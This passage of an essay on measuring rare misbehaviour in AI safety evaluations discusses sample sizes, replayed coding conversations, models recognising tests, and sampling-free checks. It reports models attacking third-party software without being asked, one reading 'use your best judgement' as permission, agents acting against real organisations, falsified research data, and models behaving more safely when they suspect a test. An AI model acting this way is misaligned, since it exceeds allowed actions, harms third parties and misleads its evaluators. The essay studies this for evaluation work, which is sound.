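| Hidden instructions (Gray Swan) | 15 attempts per scenario | Chance of at least one success | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| Falsified research data (Apollo) | 10,000 for Astra, 100 for Sol | Share of runs | 0.17% | 36% |
| Out-of-scope attacks, internet not mentioned (AISI) | 499 | Share of runs | 12.0% | not given |
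| Out-of-scope attacks, internet explicitly excluded (AISI) | 500 | Share of runs | 0.4% | not given |

The number of runs varies widely, and so does the kind of rate reported. Gray Swan's 8.5% is the share of cases where at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, so it can't be compared directly with Apollo's 0.17%, which is an average. OpenAI also tests its models against simulated attackers who adapt over several turns. It plots those results against the number of attempts, which lets readers compare models at the same number.

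Apollo needed its 10,000 runs because, with a rate of 0.17%, a test of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no falsified data. A reader might then conclude that Astra never falsifies data. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.015%.

OpenAI reports many of its results with the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. This setting may matter as much for a reasoning model as temperature does for older models. Any cap on the length of agent runs is also worth reporting, because AISI found that raising such caps changes which tasks agents can solve.

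Long agent tests can't have anything like 10,000 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median cost per success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 78% would also succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20. Twelve runs are still enough to support the main finding, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but they would be far too few to measure a rare kind of misbehaviour.

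AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This makes sense when each run costs hundreds of dollars, but the test could stop too early if the behaviour it measures is rare. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, the first 20 runs will probably contain no misbehaviour, and the estimate will look stable at zero.

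### Unrequested attacks in simulated runs

AISI's test of out-of-scope attacks gave the clearest example of a rate that evaluators could measure only by repeating runs. It placed models in a simulated cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to be available by accident and earlier attempts had failed. AISI wanted to see whether they would attack third-party software projects without being asked. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber filters.

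At these rates, a single run has a 71% chance of showing no attack by Astra and a 94% chance of showing none by Sol. Five runs would still show no attack by Sol 72% of the time. An evaluator could not have replaced the runs with a probability reading, because each attack took many steps and depended on the simulated responses. For instance, Astra's messages often included requests for permission. The automatic reply was to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval.

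The system card gives a lower rate for what appears to be the same test, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. The reason for the difference is unclear, though AISI may have changed the scenarios between the card's publication on September 3 and AISI's own publication on September 28. The card also reports that the count fell to 2 of 500 when AISI explicitly excluded the internet from the exercise, so the rate depends strongly on the instructions. Both 29.2% and 12% therefore apply to a difficult scenario with loosely worded limits, and neither is a general rate at which Astra attacks outside targets.

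Other language models simulated every tool in this test, which made it somewhat less realistic. AISI had good reason to accept that, because a test of harmful actions is more likely to cause real harm the more closely it matches real use. Earlier in 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models with live internet access, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, so the pooled rate of 8% of runs doesn't describe any one model.

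### New replies to real conversations

Developers can avoid this danger and still make the prompts realistic by taking them from past use. For the first row of the table above, OpenAI started with tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the agent's final turn, then had Sol and Astra each write a new final turn. Both models used the production software and their own production instructions. A language model supplied the tool responses and could run code in a reconstruction of the employee's workspace. An automatic monitor rated each new turn for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 meant something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

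Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. If the flags are independent, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. The test also pairs the two models task by task, so differences between tasks largely cancel out.

Drawing new replies from both models makes the comparison fairer. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of giving a bad reply to any prompt, and a developer builds a test from prompts that got a bad reply from the older one. If the developer scores the older model on its original replies, it fails every time and the new one fails 10% of the time, although they are equally safe. Redrawing the older model's replies brings its failure rate back down to 10%. OpenAI's benchmarks of difficult conversations have a related problem because the company built them around cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that their error rates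 don't represent ordinary traffic.

A false alarm rate of only 1 in 1,600 would be enough for the monitor to produce all of Astra's flags, so the comparison between 34 and 73 flags is more trustworthy than the absolute rate. But OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' reasoning, and its other tests found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop could therefore reflect misbehaviour that was harder to spot, though this is unlikely to explain all of it, since many level 3 actions would be visible without the reasoning.

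Replaying conversations makes the prompts more realistic but what follows less so. An older model wrote the earlier turns, and the new model might have handled the task differently from the start. The test also covers only one turn, so it can't show a small mistake growing into a large one. To check the simulated tools, OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real run from a pair. It wrongly picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' work differs from public use.

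Real conversations can contain private information, which makes them hard to share. OpenAI removed identifying details from the ChatGPT conversations it used in a test of factual errors, but such details can be hard to remove from code and documents. Outside researchers therefore can't easily repeat the test. OpenAI can reuse the saved tasks for every later model, though they slowly become outdated as people use the product in new ways.

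### Models that recognise a test

A test can match real use in every listed setting and still give the wrong rate if the model behaves differently when something looks like a test. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with harmful requests from StrongReject, worded as role-play. The study varied the cues in the prompt and used a monitor to find reasoning that mentioned a test. Each cell in the table gives the share of replies that were safe and, in brackets, the share that mentioned a test.

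| Cue | Mistral-Large | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% (0%) | 72% (9%) | 1% (6%) |
| Prompt announces a formal evaluation | 78% (74%) | 100% (59%) | 34% (80%) |
| Record of five ordinary conversations | 15% (15%) | 58% (17%) | 2% (59%) |
| Record of the last five test items | 92% (97%) | 99% (38%) | 7% (92%) |
| Same record, but prompt denies any evaluation | 72% (6%) | 96% (5%) | 2% (7%) |

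Announcing the evaluation made all three models much safer, though small models barely reacted. Fan and colleagues think the models changed their behaviour because they recognised a test. The last row suggests that part of the effect may instead come from the record of five harmful requests, which may make a model more cautious whether or not it suspects a test. When the prompt denied that there was an evaluation, Mistral-Large almost stopped mentioning one, yet 72% of its replies were still safe. A model can also mention a test and still reply unsafely. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned one in 92% of replies with the record, but was almost always unsafe.

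These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and recent ones mention tests unprompted far more often. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at the second-highest reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's, and in 50.6% of Astra's at the highest. Apollo considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence for or against its alignment, both because of these remarks and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

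Simple arithmetic shows why. If a model recognises a test in a share r of runs, the measured harm rate is

r × (harm rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (harm rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and the measured harm rate is 1%. If it recognises the test in 50% of runs, the harm rate in the remaining runs is 2%. If it does so in 95% of runs, that rate is 20%. Recognition could also raise the measured rate, because a model may take risks in a setting it considers fake. AISI names this as the main limitation of its attack results. It also notes that in some earlier incidents, models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds.

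Artificial formats probably make tests easier for models to recognise. On OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of runs, far less often than in Apollo's purpose-built scenarios. The comparison is rough, because the two organisations probably detected such remarks differently and may have used different reasoning efforts. The replays still contained some cues, since the rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76%. A model can also recognise a test from its environment. AISI put an agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform, and the agent worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity despite some countermeasures. It is less clear whether lettered answer options also make tests easier to recognise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that they change safety scores, but that could happen without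 the model recognising a test.

Sampling the full reasoning lets an evaluator separate out the runs in which a model mentions being tested. When OpenAI excluded every replayed task in which either model did this, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol. This is some evidence that recognizing the test didn't cause the difference, but not proof, because a model can react to a cue without writing about it, and the monitor would miss that.

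### Sampling-free checks inside a developer

Developers can see a model's probabilities, hidden reasoning and every intermediate version, which outside evaluators cannot. This lets them use sampling-free scoring to look for changes during training with little compute. A developer could save several pieces of reasoning for each of 1,000 harmful prompts and, every few hundred training steps, recompute the probability of a refusal after each piece. This takes one pass through the network per saved text. The score would have no sampling noise between versions, so it could reveal a small drift that would take many thousands of judged replies to detect.

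Reusing saved reasoning is also the main weakness, because the score misses changes in how the model reasons. In the two-path example, suppose further training makes the model conclude that the user has a legitimate purpose half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The true chance of a refusal falls from 0.80 to 0.52, but the score stays at 0.80 because the model still refuses just as often after each saved text. The developer can correct this with importance sampling, which weights each text by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. The weights would be 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the text that finds a legitimate purpose and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the other, which give the correct 0.52. But when the reasoning is thousands of tokens long, a few texts could dominate the result. A simpler precaution is to sample new reasoning periodically and check whether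 the score changes.

These checks have an even narrower role when models use tools. A developer can measure the probability that an agent's next step is one exact forbidden command, but the agent could do the same damage with many other commands. The measurement can still serve as a warning: if the probability rises tenfold between two versions, the developer has good reason to test the newer one on a full set of sampled tasks before anyone uses it.
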